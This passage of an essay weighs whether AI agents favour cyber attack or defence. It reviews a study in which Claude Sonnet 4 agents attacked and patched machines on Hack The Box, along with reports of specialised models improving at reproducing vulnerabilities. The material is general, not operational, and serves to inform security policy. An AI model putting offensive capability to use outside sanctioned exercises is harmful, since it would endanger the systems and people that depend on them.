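An older experiment directly tested whether agents are better at attacking or defending. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, staged 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing hacking legally. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. One agent on each team tried to break into the opponent's machine while another repaired the team's own. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

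A team could earn up to 300 points by capturing hidden files that prove a break-in, and up to 200 by keeping its own services running. Twelve matches were draws, most often because neither team captured anything and both kept all their services running. Only 3 of the 11 wins came from a capture. The other 8 went to the team that had kept its services running.

The answer to the researchers' question depended on what they counted as a successful defense.

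| Outcome | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

If patching one flaw counts as successful defense, defenders were clearly ahead, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 50. Under the two stricter definitions, the difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two sides were equal. A study of 46 teams could easily miss a real advantage for attackers, whose 28.3% was nearly twice the defenders' 15.2%.

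The conditions weren't equal either. Defenders started with the administrator's password to their machine, while attackers had only a network address. Defenders also got credit under the strictest definition when an attacker failed for reasons unrelated to the defense. Two of the seven researchers, Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches, work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software the agents ran on and stands to benefit from the paper's advice to adopt such tools. Claude Sonnet 4 is now far behind the best models, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

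Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 11 kept their services fully available. The others failed to, sometimes because of an unrelated change. A better understanding of attackers wouldn't have done much to prevent these failures. The defenders needed to know what their own machine was supposed to do and to test each change before relying on it.

The study's format could be used to test whether attack ability improves defense, which the study didn't do. Half of the defending agents could receive the results of a practice attack on their own machine, and the other half could get the same amount of extra time to inspect theirs. If the first group kept out more intruders without breaking more services, that would be better evidence for Zhuo and colleagues' position than any exploit count.

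### What ordinary security can handle

Most defenders arguably don't need models trained to attack. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to work at unprecedented speed and scale, but that this hadn't led to novel or sophisticated techniques. Defenders can counter familiar techniques by installing updates, requiring a second proof of identity at login, limiting what each account can do and separating parts of a network. These measures work against an AI agent for the same reasons they work against a person.

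The threat Zhuo and colleagues describe fits this view rather well. They expect agents to attack neglected systems with common flaws, which they note are often unsophisticated. Many organizations with such systems already have a list of updates they haven't installed. A working exploit might persuade a reluctant manager to act, but the organization would still have to install the updates.

OpenAI's tests also offer some evidence that good configuration can still stop strong attacking models. GPT-6 Cyber and Astra were two of the strongest available in November, and neither got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

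Specialized models can also speed up established defensive work. OpenAI reports that engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing laboratory in less than a day, which the company estimates would take at least several weeks by hand. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it malfunctions. It finds flaws without exploiting them, so a general model with no attack training might have done this job as well.

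The weakness of the ordinary remedies is that they take time. An organization that installs updates within two weeks was fairly safe when attackers needed a month to build an exploit, but it isn't if they need a day. Agents have improved quickly. In their February paper, Zhuo and colleagues listed a best score of 28.9% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities. By June, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, according to the news site CyberMaterial. There were no new techniques in August, but that may not last either, since OpenAI's system had found ten by November.

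Updates also can't fix a flaw that nobody has found, and the 588 new flaws in Linux had survived years of expert inspection. Someone had to look for them with tools at least as good as an attacker's. That is a reason for the maintainers of Linux or Firefox to have help from an attack-capable model, or from a company that runs one for them. A hospital that uses Linux benefits when it installs the patch.
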